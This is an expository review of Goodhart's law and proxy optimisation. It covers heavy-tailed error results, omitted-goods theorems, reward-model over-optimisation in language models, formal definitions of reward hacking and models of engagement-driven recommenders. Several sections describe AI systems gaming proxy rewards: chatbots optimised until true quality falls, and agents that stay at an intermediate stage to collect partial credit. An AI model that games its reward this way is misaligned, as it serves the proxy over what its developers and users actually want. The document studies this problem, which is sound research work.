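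If the company knows how large the noise is, it can easily correct the inflated scores by multiplying each one by $1/(1+s^2)$, which is 0.8 when $s=0.5$ and 0.2 when $s=2$. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests for this reason that regressional Goodhart is the easiest of the four to beat. If every item has the same noise, though, the correction leaves the ranking unchanged and recovers none of the lost value. The correction helps when some items have noisier scores than others. For example, an established shoe that scores 3 with $s=0.5$ has an expected value of 2.4, so it should rank above a new one that scores 5 with $s=2$ and has an expected value of 1.

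In this model the winner's expected value stays above that of an average item, however large $s$ becomes. An individual winner can still be worse than average, which happens about one time in twenty when $s=2$. Optimisation becomes useless or harmful on average only if something else goes wrong.

### Rare but enormous errors

Normal errors are almost never huge. Errors in click data may be different, for example if most posts have roughly accurate counts but a few receive thousands of clicks from bots. Statisticians call the distribution of an error $X$ heavy-tailed if large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve:

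$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\,\Pr(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every }t>0$$

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that selection on a proxy $V+X$ can then become worthless. They assume that $V$ and $X$ are independent and that $V$ has a finite mean. The error must be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, and its tail must be heavier than the goal's by a sufficient margin. Then

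$$\lim_{t\to\infty}E[V\mid V+X\ge t]=E[V]$$

Items that pass an extremely high threshold are no better on average than items picked at random. The proof splits the possible values of the goal value $V$ into four ranges and shows that none of them can change the average much. Intuitively, an item can pass because its goal value is huge, because its error $X$ is huge, or because both are fairly large. When the error is heavy-tailed, a huge error is by far the most common reason. The tail of $X$ is also so flat that an error of $t$ is almost as likely as an error of $t-1$, so an extra unit of goal value barely improves an item's chance of passing.

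For example, let $V$ be standard normal again, and let an error exceed $x$ with probability $1/x^2$ for $x\ge 1$. Among 1,000 items, the largest error is typically about 38, while the best goal value is about 3, so the error nearly always determines which item wins. The winner's average goal value is about 0.3 when the system chooses from 100 items, 0.08 from 1,000 and 0.003 from a million. Choosing from more items lowers this average, although never below the average for a random pick.

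In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law weak when over-optimising the proxy is useless and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between proxy and goal determines which one applies. "Harmful" can mean that stopping earlier would have been better, as in the example, or, much worse, that doing nothing would have been better.

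Engineers often try to limit such errors by keeping a new system close to the old one. If the old system shows item $x$ with probability $\pi_0(x)$ and the new one with probability $\pi(x)$, the usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

Kwa and colleagues proved that limiting this divergence gives no protection against heavy-tailed errors. For any target average score and any limit, however small, some new system reaches the target within the limit. The proof moves a probability of $c/t$ onto items that score above $t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average score, while the divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. In the example above, the old system shows an item scoring above 10,000 once in a hundred million recommendations. If the new system does so once in a thousand, the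 average score rises by about 20 at a divergence of about 0.01, compared with 5.9 for picking the best of 1,000 items.

Selecting items with high proxy scores also selects for the goal if the proxy's errors are independent of the goal and have light enough tails. Kwa and colleagues proved that the average goal value of the selected items then grows without limit as the score threshold rises, provided the goal itself has no upper limit. But independence is a strong assumption. In one of their examples, only items whose goal value is within one standard deviation of the average have any error. These errors are normally distributed, and the average error is zero at every level of the goal. Yet outstanding items are so rare that nearly all the highest scores belong to middling items with large positive errors, so the average goal value stops rising.

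In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) also drop the independence assumption and find that, for light tails, dependence does not change the nature of the effect. This result is more comforting, but the example from Kwa and colleagues shows that it cannot hold for every kind of dependence, at least when judged by the average goal value.

To test whether real errors have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues sampled the scores that two reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers, gave to tens of thousands of texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. This is somewhat reassuring about chatbots, but it is little evidence about clicks, because bots and sudden fads can inflate clicks in ways that have no equivalent in those tests.

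### Goods that the proxy leaves out

A proxy can do harm even when it contains no errors. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a proxy that perfectly measures some of the things people want and leaves out the rest. The measured and omitted things all compete for limited resources.

Their example is a content recommender whose designer cares about ad revenue ($A$), the quality of engagement ($B$), the diversity of content ($C$) and the well-being of the community ($D$). The total value and the limit on resources, such as users' attention and space on the screen, are

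$$U=A+B+C+D,\qquad A^2+B^2+C^2+D^2\le 100$$

The designers can measure the first two, so the proxy is $A+B$. Suppose the feed starts in chronological order, with $A=B=1$ and $C=D=7$, for a total value of 16. As the optimiser shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to its maximum of 20, when all four equal 5. The proxy has by then risen from 2 to 10, but it can go higher. If none of the four can fall below zero, the optimiser stops at $A=B\approx 7.1$ and $C=D=0$. The proxy and the total value are then both about 14.1, so the total is lower than it was at the start.

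Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this outcome is general. They assume that more of each good is always better and always uses more resources, and that the optimiser eventually reaches the highest possible proxy score. If the process converges, every good that the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the optimiser could reduce it, spend the freed resources on a good that the proxy counts, and get a higher score.

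That need not be a disaster, since some goods matter little, but their second theorem gives a condition under which it is. The condition is that, ignoring any lower limits on the goods, the set of states of the world that are within the resource limits and have a total value of at least $u$ is compact for every $u$. This roughly means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that either exceeds the resource limits or is worth less than $u$. Diminishing returns to every good and a few technical conditions are enough to ensure this.

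Under this condition, total value eventually falls below any given level $u$, as long as an omitted good can fall far enough. Among the states with a total value of at least $u$, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the optimiser can still raise the score by trading some of an omitted good for one that the proxy counts. So the states with the highest proxy scores must have a total value below $u$.

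Losing behavioural data can create this situation. An ad network that receives data on returns can balance sales against purchases that customers regret. If the shop stops sending that data, the network's metric omits returns, and the network may increase sales with pushier ads that also lead to more returns.

### A broken causal link

A proxy can also fail without extreme values or any competition for resources. Suppose that a shop's most interested visitors save more shoes to a wish list and also buy more. Let $T$ be a visitor's interest, $M$ the saves and $V$ the purchases, in suitable units:

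$$M=T+\varepsilon_M+a,\qquad V=T+\varepsilon_V-ka$$

The terms $\varepsilon_M$ and $\varepsilon_V$ are independent noise. The shop controls $a$, the number of shoes its app saves automatically, and $k$ measures how much a cluttered wish list puts people off buying.

In the old data, $a$ is zero. If interest and noise each have a variance of 1, visitors with one extra save make half an extra purchase on average. An analyst who treats this as cause and effect will forecast that two automatic saves per visitor will bring one more purchase. The actual change is $-2k$, which is nothing if people ignore the extra items and a loss if the clutter annoys them. (Medical statisticians know the harmful version as the surrogate paradox.)

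*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for an intermediate step can lead a system to stop short of the goal. In its example, reaching the goal earns a reward of $M$, after which the system must spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy matches the true reward, except that it also gives $M/20$ for each time step spent at a stage on the way to the goal. If a round trip takes much more than twenty time steps, the best policy under the proxy is to stay at that stage. A shop that gives its ad system partial credit for filled baskets runs a similar risk, because a person can fill baskets every day without buying anything.

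### Over-optimised reward models

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation come from language models. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and developers then use its scores to improve a chatbot. Gao and colleagues studied how the true quality of the answers changes as developers push these scores higher. Asking people about every answer would have cost too much, so they replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used its choices to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

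They optimised against each proxy in two ways: by generating $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest score, and by reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot itself. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the original chatbot, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy model and the method. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The first peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and would return to its starting level at twice that distance. The second would return to its starting level at about 2.7 times its peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then tested it successfully up to $n=60{,}000$, which shows that it can predict results beyond the data used to choose it.

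They attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart effects, in which optimisation leads to answers unlike those the proxy model learned from. Larger proxy models and more training data both improved gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance.

These experiments used GPT-3 models, which are now very old, but later work has found the same pattern in other settings. Rafailov et al. (2024) studied methods that train a chatbot on people's choices without a separate reward model, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Quality still deteriorated, often before training had gone through the data once. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a broad family of optimisation methods, the true reward either moves in one direction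 throughout or changes direction exactly once, so there is at most one best place to stop.

The size of the dataset matters most for signal loss, and Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In a simplified model, answers have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. A system that has learned from $M$ comparisons, and stays within a KL divergence of $K$ from one that knows nothing about the rewards, can gain at most

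$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The proof bounds the gain in two ways. A system close to one that chooses blindly cannot choose very well. And $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, so the system cannot do better than the best of those, which is the earlier best-of-1,000 problem again. Aouad and colleagues tested the square-root-of-logarithm pattern with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gold score, and about 95% or more when they made a third of the labels wrong.

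The formula implies that losing data often does less harm than one might expect. With $p=1$, a fall from 300,000 comparisons to 30,000 lowers the upper limit by about 9%, although the system should also stop optimising sooner. But this applies only when the remaining comparisons still concern the right goal. That is roughly true for an ad network that has lost 90% of its purchase records at random, but not for one that has replaced them with clicks.

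### When a gap becomes reward hacking

Machine learning researchers call it "reward hacking" when a system scores well on a proxy but badly on the true goal, though they disagree about how badly it has to do. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, under which a proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the goal.

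Almost no useful proxy meets this standard, even if it ranks every item correctly. Suppose that posts A, B and C have goal values of 0, 1 and 10 and proxy values of 0, 5 and 10. A feed that shows A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time averages 4 on both measures. Showing only B instead raises the proxy average to 5 but lowers the goal average to 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, if a system can use any random mix of actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the mixes as the goal does, or if one of the two measures is constant. This is because averages are linear in the shares of the mix, so the goal and the proxy each rise fastest in one direction. Unless those directions are the same, some change to the mix raises one measure and lowers the other. Useful unhackable proxies can exist when the system must choose from a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*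 (2026) corrects the conditions for this finite-list result. It also proves a similar impossibility for systems that plan with an imperfect learned model of the world, but finds no such exception for finite lists.

The definition is so strict that it does not help much in practice. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, knowing that a proxy is hackable does not tell us whether the policy it leads to is beneficial or harmful. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, offers a more practical test. It starts from a base policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$, such as the feed a company already runs, and requires the proxy to correlate with the goal under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for the proxy does worse on the goal than the base policy:

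$$J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)$$

Here $J(\pi,R)$ is the expected true reward under $\pi$. By this test, picking the best of 1,000 noisy scores is not reward hacking if the company used to pick at random, but the recommender's fall from 16 to 14.1 is. The definition also explains why a good correlation in last year's logs is weak protection, because the correlation describes the old feed and optimisation produces a new one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) tries to account for this by training a system against all proxies that correlate well enough with the goal, instead of a single one.

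### Is the proxy itself the problem?

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth responds to the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's argument that simple metrics distort our values. Neth agrees that they do, but objects that calling something a proxy does not explain what is wrong with optimising it. Every proxy leaves something out, and a shop that used none could not run ads. Neth asks when the distortion leads to bad outcomes.

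Neth is not satisfied with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's answer. Their compactness condition rules out any measure of value with a lower limit, although optimisation can surely do damage even if things can only get so bad. And the harm they prove depends on omitted goods being able to fall far enough, which may not be true. Neth illustrates this with two goods, $x$ and $y$, neither of which can be negative:

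$$u=x+y,\qquad 2^x+2^y\le 20$$

If the proxy is $x$ alone, optimisation ends with $x\approx 4.25$ and $y=0$, a total of 4.25. That is a loss of 1.75 for someone who started with 3 of each, but a gain of 0.25 for someone who started with 2 of each.

Neth replies to the objection with a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted good is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that good at its minimum is worse than the present. Since full optimisation drives omitted goods to their minimum, it must then end in a worse state than today's. The condition holds for the person who started with 3 of each and fails for the one who started with 2. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that the best possible state keeps some omitted good above its minimum. It guarantees that full optimisation of the proxy misses the best outcome, but not that it causes harm.

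This account is better than a general warning about proxies because a company can ask whether it applies. For a feed, the company would ask whether losing, say, all trustworthy news would outweigh any possible gain in viewing time. But the argument is about where optimisation ends up, and Neth's model does not cover how quickly it gets there. A company that makes small changes may never reach the harmful range.

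Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regularly changing the proxy can avoid the harm, but their method requires the company to know how much each good currently matters. Neth objects that a company able to measure all that would hardly need a proxy. He more modestly suggests optimising the proxy only until things start getting worse, then stopping to look for a better one. The company would then need to know only whether the goal was rising or falling, though a shop that can no longer use purchase data to measure success may not know this either.

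## Models of recommenders that can see only engagement

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a feed that measured only ad revenue and engagement quality ended with a total value of 14.1. Their equations imply that a feed optimising $k$ of the four goods ends at $10\sqrt{k}$, so losing the measure of engagement quality would lower the total to 10.

That model assumes that the platform measures some goods perfectly. Real platforms record what people did and have to guess how much those people valued it. Several groups of researchers have modelled this guess. Most of them were not studying data loss, but their equations often imply its effects.

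### Users with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a platform that wants to make its users happy but has data only on how much they consume. It introduces the problem with the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps, and who may want more or may be hoping that the host takes the bowl away.

Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's preferences count as what the user really wants. The user views items one after another. With probability $p$, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. Each item gives the reflective self an average value of $\bar v$ until it has had enough, and after each item it wants to continue with probability $q$. Viewing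 an item means giving up $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the content's "moreishness" and $q$ its span.

A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, each with a net value of $\bar v-W$. In the second, the user has had enough but keeps going on impulse for another $p/(1-p)$ items, losing $W$ on each. The expected value of a session $S$ and its expected length $T$ are

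$$E[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p},\qquad E[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If $E[S]$ is negative, the user stays away and both are zero.

Suppose that $W=1$, that users want five items on average ($q=0.8$), and that the platform can show cooking lessons or celebrity gossip.

| Feed | Value per item | Moreishness | Items viewed | Value of the session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking lessons | 2.0 | 0.20 | 5.25 | 4.75 |
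| Half of each | 1.9 | 0.475 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| Gossip | 1.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 1 |
| More compulsive gossip | 1.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that chooses content by session length will choose gossip, and the value of a session will fall from 4.75 to 1. If it then shows gossip that is slightly harder to put down, every user will leave at once. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when content varies only in moreishness (how hard it is to put down), the feed with the longest sessions gives users a net value of zero, which leaves them on the verge of quitting.

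More engagement isn't always bad. Better lessons could raise both $\bar v$ and $q$, and users would stay longer and be happier. The paper proves that the most engaging feed can be worse for users than the best one for only two reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may have a longer span and a lower value per item, like a series of ten videos that explains what one could have. If no content has a moreishness above $\alpha$, and every value per item is within $\beta$ of some $v_0$, optimising engagement costs the user at most

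$$2\beta\,E[T^*]+\frac{\alpha(v_0+\beta)}{1-\alpha}$$

where $T^*$ is the session length under the feed that is best for the user. With $\alpha=0.05$, $\beta=0.1$, $v_0=2$ and five-item sessions, the loss is at most about 1.1. Most of that comes from $\beta$, so even small differences in value add up over a long session.

A platform cannot tell from session lengths alone which kind of content it has. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how long they wanted to stay. In the example, gossip viewers would say they wanted five items, and the three more they viewed imply a moreishness of 0.75. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest counting the people who stay away. Suppose $W$ is spread evenly across people from 0.5 to 2. Then 42% of people would find the gossip feed worth visiting, and 94% would find the lessons worth visiting. Averaged over everyone, including those who stay away, gossip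 gets 3.3 views per person and lessons get 4.9, so the better feed now has the higher average.

This remedy works because, in the model, the reflective self decides whether to visit and predicts the value of a session correctly on average. It also requires the platform to recognise people when they come back. Kleinberg and colleagues do not consider platforms that can't, but the result follows from their equations. If visitors don't log in and their cookies keep disappearing, a website would still record sessions of 8 and 5.25 items, but not the 42% and the 94%, so it would choose gossip. Its operators might later notice that total traffic had dropped, but they would struggle to tell this from a quiet month.

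In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) simulate users who act partly from habit and partly from planning. They pair a module that rewards engagement with one that penalises long sessions. Training the two together reduced addiction-like behaviour in the simulated users. The second module needs only session data, so a platform could probably run it even after losing all its offsite data.

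### Inferring value from return visits

In the two-selves model, people either visit or stay away. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) let the rate of visits rise and fall with the user's experience, and try to infer the user's values from the timing of visits. They reason that a clickbait session may bring someone back within hours, but a useful session raises their chance of returning for a much longer period.

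They use a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events. Seismologists use it for aftershocks. The rate of visits at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t)=\mu+\sum_{t'<t}\left[\alpha_1(t')\,\beta_1e^{-\beta_1(t-t')}+\alpha_2(t')\,\beta_2e^{-\beta_2(t-t')}\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is the background rate, and the sum runs over past visits $t'$. Each visit triggers an average of $\alpha_1$ further visits through impulse and $\alpha_2$ through usefulness, and both numbers depend on what the platform showed. The decay rates satisfy $\beta_1>\beta_2$, so impulse fades faster.

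The paper's main simulations use $\beta_1=4$ and $\beta_2=1$. If time is measured in days, a session that is equally moreish and useful raises the visit rate mostly through impulse at first. The two effects are equal after about 11 hours. After two days, usefulness contributes about 100 times as much as impulse, so nearly all the information about value comes from late returns.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data on visits will determine all the parameters under three conditions. The decay rates must differ, the content must vary enough to show how the user reacts to every feature, and the content of a session must not depend on the timing of the user's earlier visits. Ordinary recommenders break the last condition whenever they personalise a feed using past visits, so it is probably the hardest to meet in practice.

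In tests on simulated users, ranking items by their estimated usefulness achieved the highest utility possible. Ranking by engagement achieved little more than half of that when impulse and usefulness diverged even slightly. When the decay rates were equal, the method could not separate the two motives. It also needs a lot of data, and one test used about a million sessions from a single simulated user. Pooling data from people who behave alike, as the paper suggests, would help. These tests do not show that the method works on a real platform.

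*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) uses a simpler rule, in which a user's visit rate rises after a session if the session's utility exceeds a fixed decay rate, and falls otherwise. If the recommendations are regularly too poor, the rate drops to zero and the user leaves. Long sessions also deplete the user's interest in this model, which gives a platform a reason to interrupt people who are still watching.

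Both approaches depend on recognising the same person over time. Agarwal and colleagues don't discuss what happens when a website can't do this, but it follows from their equation. Suppose that the effect of a useful session fades slowly, with $\beta_2=0.1$ per day, and the site loses track of anyone who has been away for seven days. About half ($e^{-0.7}$) of the returns that useful sessions trigger directly would then look like visits from new people. Nearly all the impulsive returns happen within a day or two, so the site would still record them. Useful content would therefore look less useful than it is, while the data on clickbait would be almost complete.

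### Why engagement favours popular items

An engagement-maximising platform can also fail people who have no trouble with self-control. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar show this in *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) with a model of repeated choices. At each visit, the platform recommends a set of items, and the user picks the best one or does something else. Most users prefer popular items and a minority prefer niche ones. The platform does not know at first which kind a user prefers, but can learn this from the user's choices.

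Let $C_t$ be the item chosen at visit $t$, with $C_t=\varnothing$ if the user picks nothing. Engagement counts the choices, while utility adds up what they were worth:

$$\text{Engagement}=E\Big[\sum_t\delta^{t-1}\mathbf 1\{C_t\neq\varnothing\}\Big],\qquad \text{Utility}=E\Big[\sum_t\delta^{t-1}\big(U_{C_t}+\varepsilon_{C_t,t}\big)\Big]$$

The discount factor $\delta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the platform values later visits. $U$ is the user's lasting taste for an item, and $\varepsilon$ is the user's random mood on the day.

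Engagement has a ceiling, because a user cannot do more than pick something every time. In the standard logit model of choice, a set of popular items with total weight $V_P$ gets a pick with probability $V_P/(V_P+1)$. Better recommendations can therefore raise engagement by at most

$$1-\frac{V_P}{V_P+1}=\frac{1}{V_P+1}$$

per visit. Utility has no such limit, so a user who discovers a lifelong favourite adds little more to engagement than one who finds something tolerable.

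For example, suppose the platform shows two items at a time. Each popular item has a weight of 2 for everyone, while a niche item has a weight of 100 for its fans and 0 for everyone else. In the logit model, expected utility is the logarithm of one plus the total weight, up to a constant.

| Items shown | Chance of a pick: most users | Chance of a pick: niche fans | Utility: most users | Utility: niche fans |
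|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two popular | 80% | 80% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| One of each | 67% | 99% | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| Two niche | 0% | 99.5% | 0 | 5.3 |

If 5% of users are niche fans, showing everyone one item of each kind on their first visit lowers the average chance of a pick by about 12 percentage points, but identifies 97% of the fans. Showing those fans two niche items from then on raises the average by just under one point per visit. It takes 13 later visits to make up for the first visit's loss in engagement, but only two to make up for its loss in utility.

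Besbes and colleagues prove that, for any fixed discount factor, always showing popular items is the only engagement-optimal policy if the minority is small enough. Their PEAR policy starts with a diverse set of recommendations and adapts to each user's choices. If the platform gives enough weight to future visits, PEAR comes close to the best possible engagement and utility. The two theorems are compatible because, for such a platform, the engagement lost in a short experiment is small relative to the total over many visits. Showing several items at once also limits the loss, since a user who dislikes the niche item can still pick the popular one beside it.

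PEAR can still work with engagement data, as long as the platform can link a person's choices across visits. The model implies that a platform that loses this link also loses the benefit of exploring. In the example, a platform that loses each user's history after ten visits would never recover the engagement it gave up by exploring, so a platform maximising engagement would show only popular items. One that valued utility would still explore, but would have to start again each time it lost a user's history. Losing the link therefore gives platforms a motive to favour popular items, in addition to the statistical drift that Korganbekova and Zuber found when Wayfair's algorithm learned from shorter histories.

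### Measuring a hidden value with an anchor

Platforms record many behaviours besides picking an item, and some are better evidence of value than others. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, treat value as a hidden variable $V$, equal to 1 if the user values an item and 0 if not. They want to estimate the probability that $V=1$ given everything the user did. This requires an anchor, a behaviour $A$ whose relation to value the designers assume. For Twitter notifications, Milli et al. chose pressing the "See less often" button, and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

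Let $b$ be a pattern of other behaviours, such as "clicked and replied". The platform can count how often $b$ occurs with and without the anchor:

$$P(A=a,\,b)=\sum_{v\in\{0,1\}}P(V=v,\,b)\,P(A=a\mid V=v,\,b)$$

This gives two equations, for $a=0$ and $a=1$, with two unknowns, $P(V=0,b)$ and $P(V=1,b)$. The platform can solve them if it knows how often people press the button when they value an item and when they don't.

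In the simplest case, people press the button on a share $r$ of the notifications they don't value, whatever else they did. The solution is then

$$P(V=1\mid b)=1-\frac{P(A=1\mid b)}{r}$$

Suppose people value half of all notifications and press the button on 2% of them. Then $r$ is 4%. If they press it on 1.4% of the notifications they click, they value 65% of those. If they press it on 0.4% of the notifications they reply to, they value 90% of those. So a reply is better evidence of value than a click, and nobody had to choose the weights by hand.

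The full model relies on three assumptions about the anchor. The anchor must carry information about value whatever else the user did, and no other behaviour may depend on it. Once someone has pressed the button, the behaviours that made a press more likely must add no further information about value. To estimate how often people click on notifications they value and on ones they don't, Milli and colleagues compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones, a step they call heuristic.

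They fitted three versions of the model to three days of data from millions of users. The table shows the estimated probability that a user values a notification, given each behaviour.

| Behaviour | All behaviours independent given value | No link from clicking or opening to "See less often" | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 0 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Open from the phone's home screen | 0 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
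| Watch a video | 0 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Reply | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

In the second version, watching a video lowered the estimated probability that a user valued a notification below its starting value of 0.5. This happened because people often click on something to find out what it is before asking to see less of it. Once the model included this link, the estimates looked sensible, but that doesn't show that users would be happier with a feed built on them.

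The paper expresses scepticism about any behaviour-based measure of value on a platform that can observe only clicks. It argues that platforms should give users richer ways to respond.

If the anchor disappears, the two equations reduce to one, $P(b)=P(V=0,b)+P(V=1,b)$. Every way of splitting the total between $V=0$ and $V=1$ then fits the data equally well, and collecting more clicks and replies would not help. Some hidden-variable models can be estimated without an anchor if several behaviours are independent given value, but the first column of the table suggests that this assumption is badly wrong for Twitter. The platform could keep using its old estimates, but could not update them when behaviour changed. Milli and colleagues mention a likely case: watching a video presumably became weaker evidence of value once Twitter began playing videos automatically.

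Losing a behaviour other than the anchor is often less serious, because the platform can still use the anchor to estimate the value of the behaviours that remain. Clicks and opens are an exception, because without them the platform could not model why people press the button, and its estimates might be as wrong as those in the second column.

Twitter's anchor is a button in its own app, so Apple's tracking prompt would not remove it. An ad network is in a weaker position, because a natural anchor for clicks on shoe ads would be whether the customer bought and kept a pair, and that record comes from the shop.

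### Choosing weights for noisy signals

Most platforms still choose the weights themselves. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, ask what the best weights would be if two producers compete for one user's attention and one of them offers a better item. For behaviour $j$, the value-faithfulness $VF_j$ is how far the better item is ahead, on average, in the predicted behaviour. The variance $\sigma_j^2$ measures the error in the prediction. If the errors are normal and independent, the best weights for the user satisfy

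$$w_j\propto\frac{VF_j}{\sigma_j^2}$$

Suppose the better shoe is ahead by 0.2 on clicks, with a variance of 0.04, and by 1 on purchases, with a variance of 0.5. Clicks and purchases should then be weighted 5 to 2, even though the better shoe's lead is five times as large on purchases.

Milli, Pierson and Garg tested the rule on about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They used six reactions, and assumed that "love" showed real value and that the others showed value to the extent that they correlated with it. They then ranked each month's most-viewed links in 2017 using weights estimated from the month before. Their weights produced more value than Facebook's own, which gave every emoji five times the weight of a like, and more than weights based on value-faithfulness alone. This result depends on the assumption about "love", but the top links also contained less misinformation and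 came from better-rated websites, though the calculation used neither measure.

The model also gives a price for each lost signal, although the paper does not work it out. Putting the best weights into its formula for the chance that the better item ranks first gives

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_j\frac{VF_j^2}{\sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Each behaviour adds one term to the sum, and losing it removes that term.

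| Data available | Best weights, clicks to purchases | Chance that the better shoe ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and all purchases | 5 to 2 | 89% |
| Clicks and a third of purchases | 5 to 0.67 | 82% |
| Clicks only | All on clicks | 76% |

The middle row assumes that losing two thirds of the records triples the variance. If the company kept its old weights, the figure would be 79%, so giving purchases less weight would recover some of the loss. The calculation treats missing purchases as extra noise. If buyers whose purchases are still recorded differ from those whose purchases are missing, value-faithfulness changes too.

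Producers can also inflate the behaviours that a platform rewards. In the model, this does not affect the user, because both producers find inflation equally hard, make the same effort and cancel each other out. That effort is still wasted, so producers are better off when the platform gives weight to behaviours that are hard to manipulate. In the shoe example, the model implies that sellers would put nearly three times as much effort into inflating clicks after the platform lost its purchase data. If the seller of the worse shoe found clickbait easier to produce, the efforts would no longer cancel, and the worse shoe would rank first more often.

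## Tests on logged data: weaker labels and shorter histories

Milli, Pierson and Garg's model gives a value for each lost signal, but the shoe example used invented numbers. To get real ones, researchers delete or blur part of a complete log, train a model on what remains and measure how well it predicts what people did. These offline tests take few resources, and because the researchers keep the deleted data, they can check the weakened model's predictions against the full record.

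### Clicks, site visits and purchases in 58 campaigns

Dalessandro and three colleagues compared three labels using banner ad campaigns from 2011, so their results come from an older web. They released the study as a working paper in 2012 and published it in a journal in 2015. All four had ties to m6d, the ad-targeting company that ran the campaigns.

In each of 58 campaigns, m6d showed ads to about 5,000 randomly chosen browsers a day for one to five months. Random selection matters because a company that advertises only to likely buyers has no data on how everyone else would have responded. The sample excluded browsers known to have clicked on the brand's ads, visited its site or bought from it. For each browser in the sample, m6d recorded whether the person clicked on the ad, visited certain pages of the advertiser's site, or bought something within seven days.

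The researchers then trained three logistic regression models for each campaign, one on each outcome, using the same inputs for all three. They tested each model on how well it predicted who would buy.

One measure of success was the AUC, or area under the curve. It equals the probability that a model $f$ gives a randomly chosen buyer a higher score than a randomly chosen non-buyer:

$$\text{AUC}=\Pr\big(f(x_{\text{buyer}})>f(x_{\text{non-buyer}})\big)$$

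A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The other measure, lift, is the share of all buyers found in the highest-scoring 20% of browsers, divided by 20%, so guessing gives a lift of 1.

Models trained on clicks had an average AUC of 0.49, no better than chance. Models trained on purchases averaged 0.53 and reached about 0.6 in the few campaigns with well over 100 purchases. Models trained on site visits did better than both. The table gives the average lifts.

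| Inputs | Trained on clicks | Trained on site visits | Trained on purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic cookie statistics, such as age and pages visited | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.00 |
| The same, plus browser and operating system | 0.80 | 1.53 | 1.25 |
| The same, plus visits to 100 common websites | 0.91 | 1.61 | 1.21 |

Suppose 100 people in an audience are going to buy. A random fifth of the audience contains 20 of them on average. With the full inputs, the fifth chosen by the site-visit model contains 32, the fifth chosen by the purchase model contains 24, and the fifth chosen by the click model contains 18.

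The label mattered far more than the inputs. Removing browsing history and browser details from the site-visit model lowered its lift from 1.61 to 1.54, whereas training it on clicks instead of site visits lowered it to 0.91. This comparison probably understates the value of browsing history, because the test used 100 websites and m6d normally used up to 50 million.

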